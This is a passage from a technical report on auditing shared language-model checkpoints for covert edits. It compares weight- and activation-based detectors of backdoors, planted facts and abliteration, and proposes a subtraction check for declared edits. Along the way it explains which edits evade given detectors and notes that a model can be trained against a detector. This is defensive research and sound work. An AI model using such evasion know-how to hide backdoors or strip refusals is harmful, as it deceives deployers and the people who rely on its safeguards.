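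The studies also examine different matrices. Lelle copied internal outputs from a clean adapter into a poisoned one as it ran, to find which parts carried the backdoor. Copying the MLP down-projection's outputs in four consecutive layers cut the attack's success from 73% to 3%, while copying the value projection's outputs never brought it below 47%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector uses only attention matrices, so it would not examine the MLP down-projection, the part of Lelle's adapters that mattered most to the backdoor.

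### Tests for edited facts

Adapter detectors are a poor fit for planted facts, which usually change a single MLP matrix. Youssef and colleagues propose a test for such edits that does not need the reference model. They split the suspect matrix, rather than ΔW, into rank-one pieces and remove the strongest 0 to 15 of them, which gives 16 versions of the model. Each version continues 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens, and the test counts the different continuations for each passage.

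The reasoning is that a planted fact can become one of the strongest pieces of its matrix, so removing it should disturb the output more than removing a piece that training put there. In GPT-J, the versions produced an average of 2.46 different continuations after a ROME edit and 1.37 without one. In Llama 3 8B, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. The smaller gap fits the earlier finding that a ROME edit is less dominant in Llama 3.

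Averages do not show how often the test would misjudge a single matrix. The comparison also covers only matrices with a ROME edit and matrices with no edit. The method does not depend on whether the new fact is true, so a declared correction should raise the count as much as a lie.

The test would probably give a result near the unedited figure for an ablation. An ablation removes a direction and adds no strong new piece, so the matrix's strongest pieces should change little. If experiments confirmed this, the count would help tell a planted fact from an ablation, which E1 cannot do.

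Youssef and colleagues also extract the content of an edit. They trained the unedited parts of a model to output the inserted answer when given only the edited matrix. On new facts involving the same kinds of relation, this worked in 88% to over 99% of cases, depending on the model and editing method. An auditor could compare the output with the declaration. But the training used only edited matrices, so the system never learned to report that there was no edit. It would presumably output some answer for an ablated matrix too.

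Earlier work examined individual facts instead of weights. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of deciding whether an answer comes from a model's original training or from a later edit. Its AdaBoost classifier, which combined many simple decision rules, used the model's internal state at the end of a question and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities.

ROME edits were easy to recognise in this way because they made the model unusually confident, and a straight line separated the internal states of edited and unedited facts. Edits by MEND and MALMEN, which train a second network to compute the weight change, did not separate like that. The method assumes that the auditor knows which fact to ask about, which Youssef and colleagues later called highly impractical. The clean class in the 2024 study consists of facts from pretraining, so it likewise contains no declared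 corrections.

### Declared edits outside the clean sets

The algebra shows what the three detectors built for fine-tuned models and adapters would compute for common declared edits, including edits nobody has tested them on. The ablation and steering rows assume that the developer edited both output matrices in every layer.

| Declared edit | Directions used by Zhong and Raghunathan | Statistics used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Sizes used by Lelle |
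|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation | r, plus rounding noise | Concentration 1 in the output projection; no change in the other three | Nonzero in 2 of 7 matrices per layer |
| Amplified steering direction | The steered direction, plus rounding noise | The same as for an ablation of that direction at the same strength | The same as for that ablation |
| Steering vector stored as a bias | None | No change | All zero |
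| One-fact correction by ROME | One direction in one MLP matrix | No change | One nonzero value among 196 |
| Single-token patch | None | No change | All zero |

Where the table shows no change, the detector's input is the same as for an untouched model, so it would also miss a malicious edit of the same form. A clean result from an attention-only detector is therefore no evidence about whether a model contains planted facts or altered token embeddings.

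A rough estimate of Lelle's statistic suggests that the detector would label an ablation of Qwen 2.5 1.5B a backdoor. A typical single-direction edit in this model is 2.6% of the size of the matrix. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the change per entry is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the 56 output matrices and zero in the other 140. The standard deviation across all 196 is then 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice Lelle's threshold. If typical weights were below about 0.009, the standard deviation would be below the threshold and the detector would not flag the ablation.

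In one of Lelle's own experiments, clean adapters fell outside the sampled class. A threshold set on adapters of rank 16 flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32, which were trained on the same task and data. At rank 8, it missed all three poisoned ones. Setting a new threshold for each rank restored perfect separation, so the statistic was still informative, but changing one ordinary training setting had made the old threshold useless. An ablation differs from the calibration adapters far more, because it changes fewer matrices, has a different rank and involves no training on examples.

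The perfect scores apply only to the benign adapters the researchers sampled, which were trained on eight public datasets in one study and on a single filtering task in the other. The scores don't measure how often the detectors would falsely flag abliterated models, steering merges or corrected facts. Adding such edits to the clean sets would supply that rate, but a weight-only detector still could not recognise concealment. Two uploaders can publish identical ablated weights, one with a label and one without, and any calculation on those weights gives the same result for both.

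## Audits that add evidence from activations

E1 can take the same value for an edit that removes refusal, one that strengthens it and one unrelated to it. An auditor can often tell these apart by running the candidate on prompts and recording its activations. Hurtado combines one such measurement with E1, while Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, uses activations alone. Both look for models that have lost their refusals, so for them flagging an abliterated model is a correct detection. For an auditor searching for concealed changes, it is a false alarm if the model's label discloses the edit.

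### The activation gap ratio

Hurtado pairs each of 500 harmful requests from public test sets with a harmless request on a similar topic that opens with the same verb, so a difference between the groups is less likely to reflect subject matter or phrasing. He runs the reference model on both groups, records the residual stream at the last token of each request, and computes a refusal direction r for each layer from the difference between the two averages. Because r comes only from the reference model, editing the candidate cannot change it.

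The gap of a model M is

gap(M) = average of rᵀ(μ − ν) over the middle layers

where μ and ν are M's own average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The middle layers run from about one third to two thirds of the way through the model, which makes 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-2 7B. The activation gap ratio is

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference)

An exact copy of the reference model has a ρ of 1, and a model that no longer separates the two groups along r has a ρ near 0. Activations are larger in some model families than in others, so dividing by the reference model's gap makes ρ comparable across families.

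Take the earlier example, with harmful average (4, 5), harmless average (1, 1), r = (0.6, 0.8) and a gap of 5. Suppose the candidate's averages are (3.2, 0.4) and (1.2, 1.4). They differ by (2, −1), whose dot product with r is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so ρ = 0.4/5 = 0.08. The candidate's averages are still 2.2 apart, so the model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently. ρ is low because it measures only the difference along r, the direction that drives refusal.

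Real models behave similarly. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) measured the full distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in Llama-2 7B and two Qwen 2.5 models. Abliteration cut refusal rates from 93–100% to 14–21% but shortened the distance by only 26% to 38%. In two families of abliterated models, Hurtado found ρ between 0.04 and 0.24. The two studies used different layers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the distance between the two averages lies outside the refusal direction.

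An ablation also shortens the activations, which could lower ρ without changing what they represent. To check, Hurtado rescaled every activation to length one and recomputed ρ. The values rose only slightly, to between 0.07 and 0.32, so most of the drop comes from the removed direction.

### Adding ρ to E1

A low ρ and a high E1 both point to abliteration. To add them, Hurtado first standardises each one: he subtracts its average over a comparison set of models and divides by its standard deviation there. Writing z for this step, the score is

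s = z(−ρ) + z(E1)

Because of the minus sign, a low ρ raises the score. Suppose that ρ averages 0.6 in the comparison set with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that E1 averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Four invented checkpoints would then score as follows.

| Checkpoint | ρ | E1 | z(−ρ) | z(E1) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abliteration | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.58 |
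| Several refusal directions removed | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Safety-strengthened model | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.33 | −2.33 |

The ordinary abliteration's summed score is almost five units higher than the ordinary fine-tune's. But the safety-strengthened model scores nearly the same as the model that lost several refusal directions, so no threshold would reliably separate them. Because a high score on one measure can offset a low score on the other, summing helps detect unusual ablations but also makes false alarms on unusual benign edits more likely.

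### The test on 94 checkpoints

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 uncensored checkpoints and 37 benign edits from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning. He ran everything on one workstation, which limited how many models he could process. Of the 273 checkpoints on his list, 71 received both a label from the automated judge and a detector score. He excluded 14 of these because they still refused, so his detection rates describe only edits that worked.

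For the held-out results, he set the threshold on all families but one, applied it to the remaining family, and repeated this for each family. The detection and false-alarm rates below come from that procedure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign models that the audit passed. The AUC comes from the full set of 94.

| Measure | AUC | Held-out detection | Held-out false alarms | Held-out balanced accuracy |
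|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| E1 | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Sum of both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

With fixed thresholds on the full set, a ρ below 0.5 flagged 63% of the uncensored models and 14% of the benign ones. An E1 of at least 0.5 flagged 90% and 22%, as reported earlier. The sum did better than either measure alone, detecting 93% of the uncensored models with 14% false alarms at the threshold that best separated the two groups.

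The two measures miss different models. Heretic's multi-direction edits often leave ρ fairly high, because a single direction covers only part of what Heretic removed. In models trained to reason at length, the decision to refuse can form during the reasoning, after the last token of the request, which ρ does not measure. Both kinds of edit were still concentrated in the weights, so E1 detected them. The sum missed four uncensored models, all ordinary abliteration variants.

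The gain from adding ρ to E1 is less certain than it appears in the table. The AUC rose by 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.09, which only just excludes zero. The held-out false-alarm rate was 11% (4 of 37 models), with an interval of 3% to 22%. These intervals treat the checkpoints as independent, but many public abliterations come from the same few programs and original models, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

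Some of the 37 benign models may also have lost refusals by accident. Hurtado chose them by the kind of edit they had received, and Abu Shairah and colleagues cite studies in which even harmless fine-tuning undid a model's refusals. If ρ is low in such a model, the reading is correct and the label "benign" is misleading.

### What sets off each measure

To test what ρ responds to, Hurtado removed the refusal direction from one model in the usual way and a direction orthogonal to it from another. After the refusal direction was removed, ρ fell to about 0 and the judge marked 75% of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe. After the orthogonal direction was removed, ρ stayed at about 0.99 and the model kept refusing, with no unsafe answers. E1 was nevertheless 1.0 for the orthogonal edit.

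E1 flagged an edit that ρ did not flag, but that edit did not remove refusal. In an audit for refusal removal, E1 therefore gave a false alarm and ρ was correct. The same pattern should appear in any declared edit that removes or amplifies a direction unrelated to refusal, such as one for long-winded replies. Hurtado instead takes the result as evidence that E1 makes up for the narrowness of ρ.

Safety-strengthened models are a harder case, because their edits do involve refusal. Hurtado's control, the abliterated model whose E1 was 1.0 even after training had restored its refusals, used the defence from Abu Shairah and colleagues. The defence fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples to spread refusal over many directions. Of these, 4,289 pair a harmful request with a long refusal made up of an overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. In the original experiments, Llama-2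 7B with the defence still refused 93% of harmful requests after abliteration, compared with 21% without it.

If the original model was the reference, the earlier ablation alone could explain the control's E1, because Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes the trace an ablation leaves, even when refusals return. Abu Shairah and colleagues separately published a rank-one safety edit that is a cleaner example, because it starts from an ordinary model and its E1 is 1 by construction.

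None of the 37 benign models is safety-strengthened, and Hurtado acknowledges that this makes the reported false-alarm rates optimistic. E1 flagged 8 of the 37. It would also have flagged any models with the rank-one safety edit, so adding ten of them would have raised its false-alarm rate from 22% to 38%. The effect on the combined score depends on ρ, which should stay near 1 if the edit pushes harmful and harmless activations equally far. In the invented example above, a ρ near 1 gave a score close to that of a multi-direction ablation.

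The same reasoning applies exactly to a steering vector b stored as a bias. The bias adds b to both averages, and (μ + b) − (ν + b) = μ − ν, so the gap at that point in the model stays the same for any b. A vector that makes the model refuse everything would still leave ρ at 1 there, although later layers could respond to the two groups differently. E1 doesn't detect the vector either, because the output matrices have not changed.

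#### The wrong reference model

The audit can still work after an honest mistake about the reference model. When Hurtado compared the abliterated Qwen3 model with the pretrained version, E1 fell to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the model. At 0.77, the other components together have 0.23/0.77, or 30%, of the strongest component's squared size, so the publisher's own instruction training was a small change compared with the ablation. Heavier instruction training would lower E1 further.

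The effect on ρ could be much larger in other families. Calculating ρ involves dividing by the reference model's gap, so the result is unreliable when that gap is small. Messenger found that harmful and harmless requests were 5.67 standard deviations apart in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.69 apart in the pretrained version. Dividing by a gap that small could give a high ρ for a model that has lost most of its refusals. Results from one Qwen3 checkpoint don't show how well the audit tolerates this mistake in other families.

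Refusal directions can also help identify a candidate's model family. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use them as a fingerprint that stays similar after fine-tuning, merging and saving at lower precision. Removing a model's safety training lowers the similarity, but the model still resembles its own family more than unrelated ones. The fingerprint could expose a false claim about a model's family, but an auditor still needs the exact parent, ideally a copy signed by its publisher.

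### Do merges cause the false alarms?

At the threshold that best separated the two groups, the combined score falsely flagged 5 of the 37 benign models. Hurtado says these false alarms concentrate in merges, which he considers the most aggressive benign edits, and infers that the audit is not simply flagging every low-rank edit. More of the false alarms were fine-tunes (3 of 26) than merges (2 of 9), so the claim that they concentrate in merges rests on the rates, which were 22% for merges and 12% for fine-tunes.

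Chance could easily produce that difference. If five false alarms fell at random on these 35 models, an average of 5 × 9/35, or about 1.3, would fall on merges, and two or more would do so 38% of the time. Reliably detecting a real difference between 12% and 22% would take roughly 220 models of each kind.

The claim might still be true. Averaging several models can concentrate the weight difference along what they share, as the earlier example of four merged models showed, which is a reason to expect a high E1 in some merges. But many fine-tunes have a high E1 for other reasons, and five cases are too few for an auditor to treat either kind of model as the usual source of false alarms.

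### Two models called "abliterated"

Messenger's scanner doesn't need the reference model's weights. It runs the candidate on 16 pairs of contrasting prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests that a model should refuse. For each concept, it computes a direction from the candidate's own activations and measures the separation, the distance between the two groups' average activations along that direction divided by the typical spread within each group. A separation above 3.5 passes, one from 2 to 3.5 triggers a warning, and one below 2 is critical.

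An optional comparison with the original model checks whether the direction has changed. To pass, the candidate's direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original's, and its separation must be within 20% of the original's. In the two-number example, the candidate's averages differed by (2, −1). Without the comparison, the scanner would measure separation along that new direction and might well pass the model. The comparison would fail it because the cosine similarity between the new direction and r is only 0.18.

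Messenger tested 14 models: seven that their publishers had trained to follow instructions, two pretrained ones, two abliterated ones and three uncensored fine-tunes. He also gave each model 20 harmful requests and recorded how often it complied. The two models labeled abliterated have very different traces.

| | Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | Abliterated Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Separation in the original | 5.67 | 4.66 |
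| Separation after the edit | 3.33 | 4.54 |
| Direction similarity to the original, average over layers | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lowest similarity in any layer | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Harmful requests complied with, original | 57% | 5% |
| Harmful requests complied with, after the edit | 93% | 100% |

The difference comes from the editing procedure. The Llama model's editor orthogonalised the output matrices in the standard way. The Gemma model's editor reported that orthogonalisation didn't work as well on Gemma, because of the output rescaling described earlier, and used a different method. An auditor who learned from the Llama model what an abliteration looks like would probably conclude that the Gemma model was untouched, even though it complied with every harmful request.

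Messenger states that the comparison with the original catches the Gemma model, but his summary figures don't clearly support this. The average similarity is above the 0.8 minimum, and the separation drifted by about 15%, within the 20% limit. At the layer where the original Gemma model best separates the two groups, the similarity was 0.83. The model fails the check only in layers where similarity falls below 0.8, so the result depends on which layer the auditor reads.

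#### Four classes of modification

From these results Messenger draws up four classes of safety modification:

- Missing safety training leaves little separation, below 1.5. The examples are two pretrained Llama models and two Dolphin models, whose developers trained them on data without refusals.
- Standard abliteration reduces the separation and turns the direction, as in the Llama model.
- Rotation without collapse turns the direction but keeps the separation, as in the Gemma model.
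- Behavioural fine-tuning changes what the model does while leaving both the separation and the direction nearly intact.

The example of behavioural fine-tuning is DarkIdol, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. It complied with 97% of harmful requests, but its separation was 5.45, close to the original Llama's 5.67. Messenger checked every layer from 20% to 90% of the model's depth, and the separation never fell below 4. The fine-tuning might have changed only the last layers or the scores for the words that open a refusal, but he did not test this. Subtracting Llama's weights from DarkIdol's would show that somebody had changed the model, but the scanner's activation measurements do not show this.

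Three of the classes rest on a single example each, so the classes describe these 14 models better than models in general. In Messenger's fuller results, the pretrained Gemma 2 9B is an exception to the class for missing safety training. Its separation is 5.29, higher than the 4.66 of the version trained to follow instructions. A model can evidently learn to represent harmful and harmless requests differently without any safety training.

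#### How accurate the scanner is

To estimate accuracy, Messenger set the thresholds on 13 of the 14 models and classified the remaining one, repeating this for each model. This gave the expected category for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 90%. A scanner that passed every model would have scored 50%.

The scanner made four errors. It passed DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma model, and it rated the abliterated Llama model critical when that model's category called for a warning. The fourth error was on Mistral 7B Instruct, an official release that had a separation of 1.39 and complied with 95% of the harmful requests. Messenger argues that the scanner was right about Mistral and the label was wrong. That is fair if the question is whether a model will refuse. But the publisher released Mistral in that state, so an auditor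 looking for tampering would be looking for a change that never happened. ρ avoids this mistake because an unmodified Mistral compared with itself has a ρ of exactly 1.

The measurements are also noisy. Messenger estimated how much each separation would vary with a different choice of prompt pairs, and the typical 95% interval was 3.4 wide, while the warning band is only 1.5 wide. Single measurements also tend to be too high, because the scanner measures separation on the same 16 pairs it used to pick the direction, so the direction fits chance features of those pairs. For one Llama model, the reported separation of 8.37 was above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

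Hurtado ran the scanner on his own, larger set. The basic check detected 35% of the uncensored models with 6% false alarms, and the comparison with the original detected 42% with 20% false alarms. Both detection rates are far below ρ's 83%, although Hurtado designed ρ and its prompts himself. The scanner has the practical advantage of tolerating low-precision files. Saving a Llama model at 8 or 4 bits changed its separation by at most 4.4%, whereas such rounding can hide a small ΔW.

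### When abliteration is the false alarm

Another activation audit goes further and treats abliteration itself as the target of detection. Coslett (2026), in *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure*, argues that an abliterated model is no longer the model it is presented as. In published abliterated checkpoints, the structure of the activations deviated from the original model's by 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the audit's acceptance threshold. Coslett's company has applied for patents in this area. On this view, how an edit is labeled does not matter because the model has changed either way, so a declared steering merge that altered the activations enough would presumably fail too.

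Somebody looking for covert edits instead needs an audit that sets aside what the uploader has announced. The rates above show how much work declared edits and ordinary models would create. Suppose a hub checks 10,000 versions of popular chat models, of which 600 are declared abliterations, 10 have covert edits and 9,390 are ordinary, and that E1 catches covert edits as often as it catches abliterations.

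| Group | Models | Share with E1 of at least 0.5 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared abliterations | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| Covert edits | 10 | 90% (assumed) | 9 |
| Other models | 9,390 | 22% | about 2,066 |
| Total | 10,000 | | about 2,615 |

Only 9 of the 2,615 flagged models (0.34%) have a covert edit. A reviewer who spent an hour on each flagged model would need more than a year of full-time work to check them all.

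Even with better detectors, few of the flagged models would have a covert edit. With the combined score's held-out rates of 90% and 11%, the audit would flag about 1,582 models, and 0.57% of them would have one. A perfect detector would still flag 549 models, and 540 of them (98%) would be abliterations that their makers had announced. Excluding every model with "abliterated" in its name would remove those 540, but it would also miss any covert edit hidden in one of them.

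Even if the hub sets the 540 aside, at least half of the remaining flags will be real only if the detector raises at most nine false alarms among 9,390 ordinary models, a rate of about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 benign models with no false alarms, and Hurtado had 37.

These results depend on the assumed number of abliterations, and nobody knows the exact one. The 6,000 abliterated listings that WXXI News reported are about 0.3% of the more than 2 million public models that Hugging Face (2026) counted in 2025, rather than the assumed 6%. The share is probably much higher among versions of popular chat models, since those are the models people want to abliterate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories to find the safety-modified ones among them, but Messenger cites it for 8,608 safety-modified repositories.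 With only 30 declared abliterations in the 10,000, E1 would still flag about 2,227 models, because most of its false alarms come from ordinary ones.

#### Why 90% is generous

Assuming that E1 catches 90% of covert edits favours the detector. A planted fact may change only one MLP matrix, but Hurtado's E1 is averaged over two matrices in each middle layer, or 24 matrices in a 32-layer model. If an auditor counts the 23 unchanged matrices as zero, a one-fact edit has an average E1 of 1/24, or 0.04, far below any useful threshold. The poisoned model that Zhong and Raghunathan studied would also be hard to catch this way, because its trigger showed up in the twelfth-strongest direction of a matrix.

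Adding ρ makes the score worse at detecting backdoors. A backdoored model that refuses normally until the trigger appears has a ρ near 1, because none of the 500 request pairs contains the trigger, and a high ρ lowers the combined score. In the invented example, a covert edit with an E1 of 1.0 and intact refusals would score 0.33, far below an ordinary abliteration at 2.58. Owners can also evade such a detector by training a model against it, as Hurtado showed with one small model.

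An auditor looking for covert edits therefore learns more by keeping the two numbers apart than by adding them.

| | ρ well below 1 | ρ near or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **High E1** | Typical abliteration | Safety strengthening, an amplified or removed direction unrelated to refusal, some merges, some backdoors, and ablations that ρ misses |
| **Low E1** | Refusals weakened by broad retraining or by a merge with an uncensored model | Most ordinary fine-tunes, but also one-fact edits and backdoors spread over many directions |

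If the label declares an abliteration, the auditor should expect a high E1 and a low ρ. A high E1 with a ρ near 1 is more interesting on a model whose page mentions no special edit, because it indicates a concentrated change that refusal does not explain. This sorting does not identify covert edits, and several kinds could fall in the bottom right cell with most ordinary models.

*SilentCall* (2026) studies hidden backdoors in models that operate software tools, using benign fine-tunes for comparison. It measures how far training shifted the distribution of values in each weight matrix and how far it shifted activations on 500 neutral prompts. In its Qwen3 models, a weight shift more than 1.3 times that of the benign fine-tune, or an activation shift more than 1.15 times, distinguished poisoned models from benign ones. When the two had almost equal numbers of training steps, the poisoned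 models' weight shifts were still 1.25 to 1.95 times as large, although the low end of that range is below the 1.3 threshold.

The strongest signals came from early-layer MLP matrices that read from the residual stream. An ablation leaves those matrices unchanged, so a declared abliteration would lack that part of the signal. Hurtado's audit does not examine these matrices. But the thresholds depend on comparing a suspect model with a benign one that had the same training settings, and an auditor checking a stranger's upload does not have that benign model.

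## What a declared edit explains and what it leaves open

If an uploader calls a model "abliterated" and that description is true and complete, ΔW equals the change that the ablation makes to the reference model's weights, apart from rounding. An auditor can compute that change, subtract it from ΔW and examine whatever remains. The check is most useful on declared abliterations, since a detector flags them whether or not they also contain a covert edit.

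### The subtraction check

The check has five steps:

1. Download the reference model from its original publisher.
2. Compute a hash of each file and compare it with the publisher's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.
3. Apply the declared edit to the reference model. For an ablation of strength λ, this predicts a change of P = −λ r rᵀW in each edited matrix and zero everywhere else.
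4. Subtract the reference model from the candidate to get ΔW, then subtract P from ΔW.
5. Compare the remainder with rounding error in every matrix, including those that the declared edit should not have changed.

Take the earlier matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Ablating r = (0.6, 0.8) should change W by P = −[[0.72, 0.48], [0.96, 0.64]]. Suppose the candidate's difference is ΔW = −[[0.72, 0.48], [0.66, 0.64]]. The remainder, ΔW − P, is [[0, 0], [0.3, 0]], so somebody has raised one entry by 0.3 on top of the ablation. The E1 of this ΔW is 0.99, about what rounding alone would give a clean ablation of a real model, so an auditor who looked only at E1 would not notice the addition.

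In a real model, rounding keeps the remainder from being exactly zero. In bfloat16 the remainder should be about a tenth of the size of a typical edit, and no entry should be off by more than half the gap between neighbouring storable values, assuming the editor calculated at higher precision before saving. The remainder should also look like noise. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the strongest component of noise has about 3% of the noise's total size, so an extra rank-one change could be a hundred times smaller than the ablation and still stand out.

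The uploader must not choose the reference model. Hurtado audited two abliterated checkpoints against related models that were already abliterated. Because both models in each comparison had lost their refusals, ΔW shrank and ρ was 0.69 and 0.73, above the 0.5 threshold for raising a flag. He recommends relying on a hash signed by the publisher or on training records attested by secure hardware. He also suggests auditing the reference model itself, but has not tested this approach.

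Parts of the check are already published practice. Hurtado's protocol starts from a verified reference model and treats a flag as a reason for manual review instead of rejection. Abliterlitics, an open-source toolkit for examining abliterated models, subtracts weights matrix by matrix and reports the rank of each difference. Predicting an ablation and subtracting it from ΔW follow from the algebra, but I know of no measured error rates for either step.

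For merges, a tool exists that comes close to the full check. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights instead of all 15 GB. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so a merged model's sample is a weighted sum of its parents' samples, with the same mixing weights as the full merge. The tool estimates the mixing weights by least squares, requiring them to add up to 1. For one merge whose maker had published mixing weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

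The tool still called that merge ambiguous because the fitted mixture removed only 22% of the error left by the best single parent. Bin Adil and Aamir require 30%, since an ordinary fine-tune of one parent can score about 25% by chance. The merge's maker had used a method that randomly drops part of each model's changes, which no weighted sum can reproduce. So an honest declaration can leave a large remainder when the declared method involves randomness. The fit can also produce a plausible but wrong answer. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list of candidates, it gave one of the model's grandparents a weight of 0.44, which did not reflect how the model was made.

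### When the declaration is incomplete

The prediction is exact only if the uploader gives the direction, the strength for each matrix, the list of edited matrices and the storage format. Few model cards include all four. The card for hereticness' *Heretic qp 1B*, a typical example, lists the settings that determined the edit's strength across layers and reports 3 refusals in 100 test requests, down from 10. According to the card, each layer had its own direction, but the directions aren't included.

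An auditor could estimate the missing direction from harmful and harmless prompts, but the estimate would have to be extremely accurate. If its cosine similarity with the editor's direction is c, and W writes about equally along all directions, the remainder after subtracting the predicted edit is √(2(1 − c²)) times the size of the actual edit. That is 20% at c = 0.99, twice the remainder left by rounding, and 62% at c = 0.9.

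Reading the direction from ΔW works much better. Rounding tilts the top column direction of a typical ablation by only about a tenth of a degree, so the auditor can take the direction from one matrix and use it to predict the changes in the other 63 output matrices of Llama-2 7B. The test is still demanding, because the auditor fits only 4,096 numbers and one strength per matrix, and compares the result with more than half a billion entries in the attention matrices alone. If the editor used a separate direction for each layer, the auditor can still use each layer's attention matrix to predict the change in its MLP matrix. The auditor still needs prompts to show that the direction concerns refusal. A cosine similarity of 0.9 with the refusal direction estimated from those prompts would be good evidence.

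The strength comes from a formula that Hurtado published as part of an alternative detector:

λ = 1 − (rᵀW′ · rᵀW) / ‖rᵀW‖²

In the 2×2 example, rᵀW is (1.2, 0.8). An ablation at half strength leaves rᵀW′ = (0.6, 0.4), and the formula gives 1 − 1.04/2.08 = 0.5. As a detector, this measure had a held-out balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the sum of ρ and E1. It is more useful for checking a declaration, because an auditor can compare the recovered strengths with those on the card.

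The edit may also differ from the standard form. If the editor restored the row lengths, and these vary by about a fifth, the standard formula leaves about 28% of the edit unexplained. Applying the norm-preserving version to the reference model accounts for most of that 28%. If the card doesn't mention this step, the smallest-singular-value check by Huang and colleagues can reveal it. They divide that value by the matrix's median singular value and skip matrices in which the ratio was already below 0.001 before the edit. For Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, the auditor has no formula to apply, only an upper limit on the rank.

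Even a declaration that names the program used does not determine ΔW. DreamFast's *Qwen3 VL 4b Heretic*, the page for an abliterated 4-billion-parameter model, compares three runs of Heretic and a fourth version that averages several runs. Heretic's search is partly random, so each run found a slightly different direction.

| Version | Matrices changed | E1 of the changed matrices | School math accuracy (GSM8K) |
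|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 78.6% |
| Run that DreamFast published | 54 | 0.966–0.997 | 77.2% |
| Another run | 62 | 0.994–0.996 | 72.9% |
| Another run | 50 | 0.992–0.997 | 76.0% |
| Average of runs | 64 | 0.539–0.993 | 76.5% |

The label "abliterated with Heretic" would be true of all four. The three single runs support the rounding estimate of 0.99 for a one-direction edit in bfloat16. The average has more than one direction, so a rank-one prediction would not account for the whole edit, even though its maker has hidden nothing.

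Edits vary even more between makers. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* examines twelve versions of one Google model whose makers all claim to have removed its safety training. The smallest edit changed 12 matrices and one of the largest changed 329. One maker does not disclose the method at all, so an auditor has no predicted change to subtract. Another maker published two low-rank adapters and also merged each into the weights, but rounding to bfloat16 erased the edits, so ΔW for those two merged files does not contain the declared change.

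Heretic 1.3, released in May 2026, can avoid most of these problems. According to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026), the program can add a folder to the model's page that lets anyone regenerate the model byte for byte. An auditor can then check for an exact hash match, with no tolerance for rounding.

### Four checkpoints

Consider four invented checkpoints, each supposedly based on Llama-2 7B.

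The uploader of the first model declares a full-strength ablation of all 64 output matrices and supplies the direction. ΔW is nonzero in exactly those matrices, and what remains after subtracting the declared edit is indistinguishable from rounding error. The auditor can conclude that the weights contain the declared edit and no other, which is the most a weight comparison can establish. Nothing in the weights gives a hub that permits uncensored models a reason to withhold this one. The auditor still has to read the other files, and the comparison doesn't show how the model behaves.

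In the second case, the uploader's model card lists only an ablation of the 32 attention output matrices. Those changes match the prediction, but the MLP down-projection of one middle layer has changed too. Its difference has rank one, is 8% of the size of the matrix, and fails the projection test. A one-fact edit would look like this, including an honest correction that the uploader forgot to mention or that was already in the copy they started from. The auditor should ask the uploader about it. If the uploader says the edit corrected a particular person's job title, the auditor can compute the row that such an edit should have and compare it with the real one. The auditor can also search a list of names for the subject, as Sun and colleagues did. Abliteration explains only 32 of the 33 changes, so the auditor should not clear the model until an explanation fits the remaining one.

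The uploader of the third checkpoint presents it as an unmodified copy, so the predicted weight difference is zero everywhere. The hashes don't match the publisher's, but that alone is weak evidence of an edit. Abliterlitics found one checkpoint split into five files where the others had one, and another that was about 2 GB larger because it stored the output matrix twice, and neither difference affected how the model worked. Here, a matrix-by-matrix comparison shows that all 64 output matrices differ, share a column direction and pass the projection test. Prompts confirm that the direction is the refusal direction, so this is a covert abliteration. The weights could be identical to the first checkpoint's, but somebody who deployed this one in a product would be relying on refusals that no longer exist.

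The fourth is also described as an unmodified copy, but one row of its embedding matrix, and only that row, has changed. The row belongs to a padding token. Its entries were all close to zero in the reference model, and in the candidate they equal the average of all the other rows. Because that formula fully explains the new values, a repair is far more likely than a trigger. The auditor also knows which token to test. A few hundred varied texts containing it would be a reasonable test, although they might miss a trigger that also needs a second token. The fix is probably harmless, but it doesn't meet this report's definition of a benign edit until the uploader discloses it on the model card.

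### Effects that nobody declared

A clean remainder shows that the uploader made the declared edit, but the edit may also have effects the uploader did not intend.

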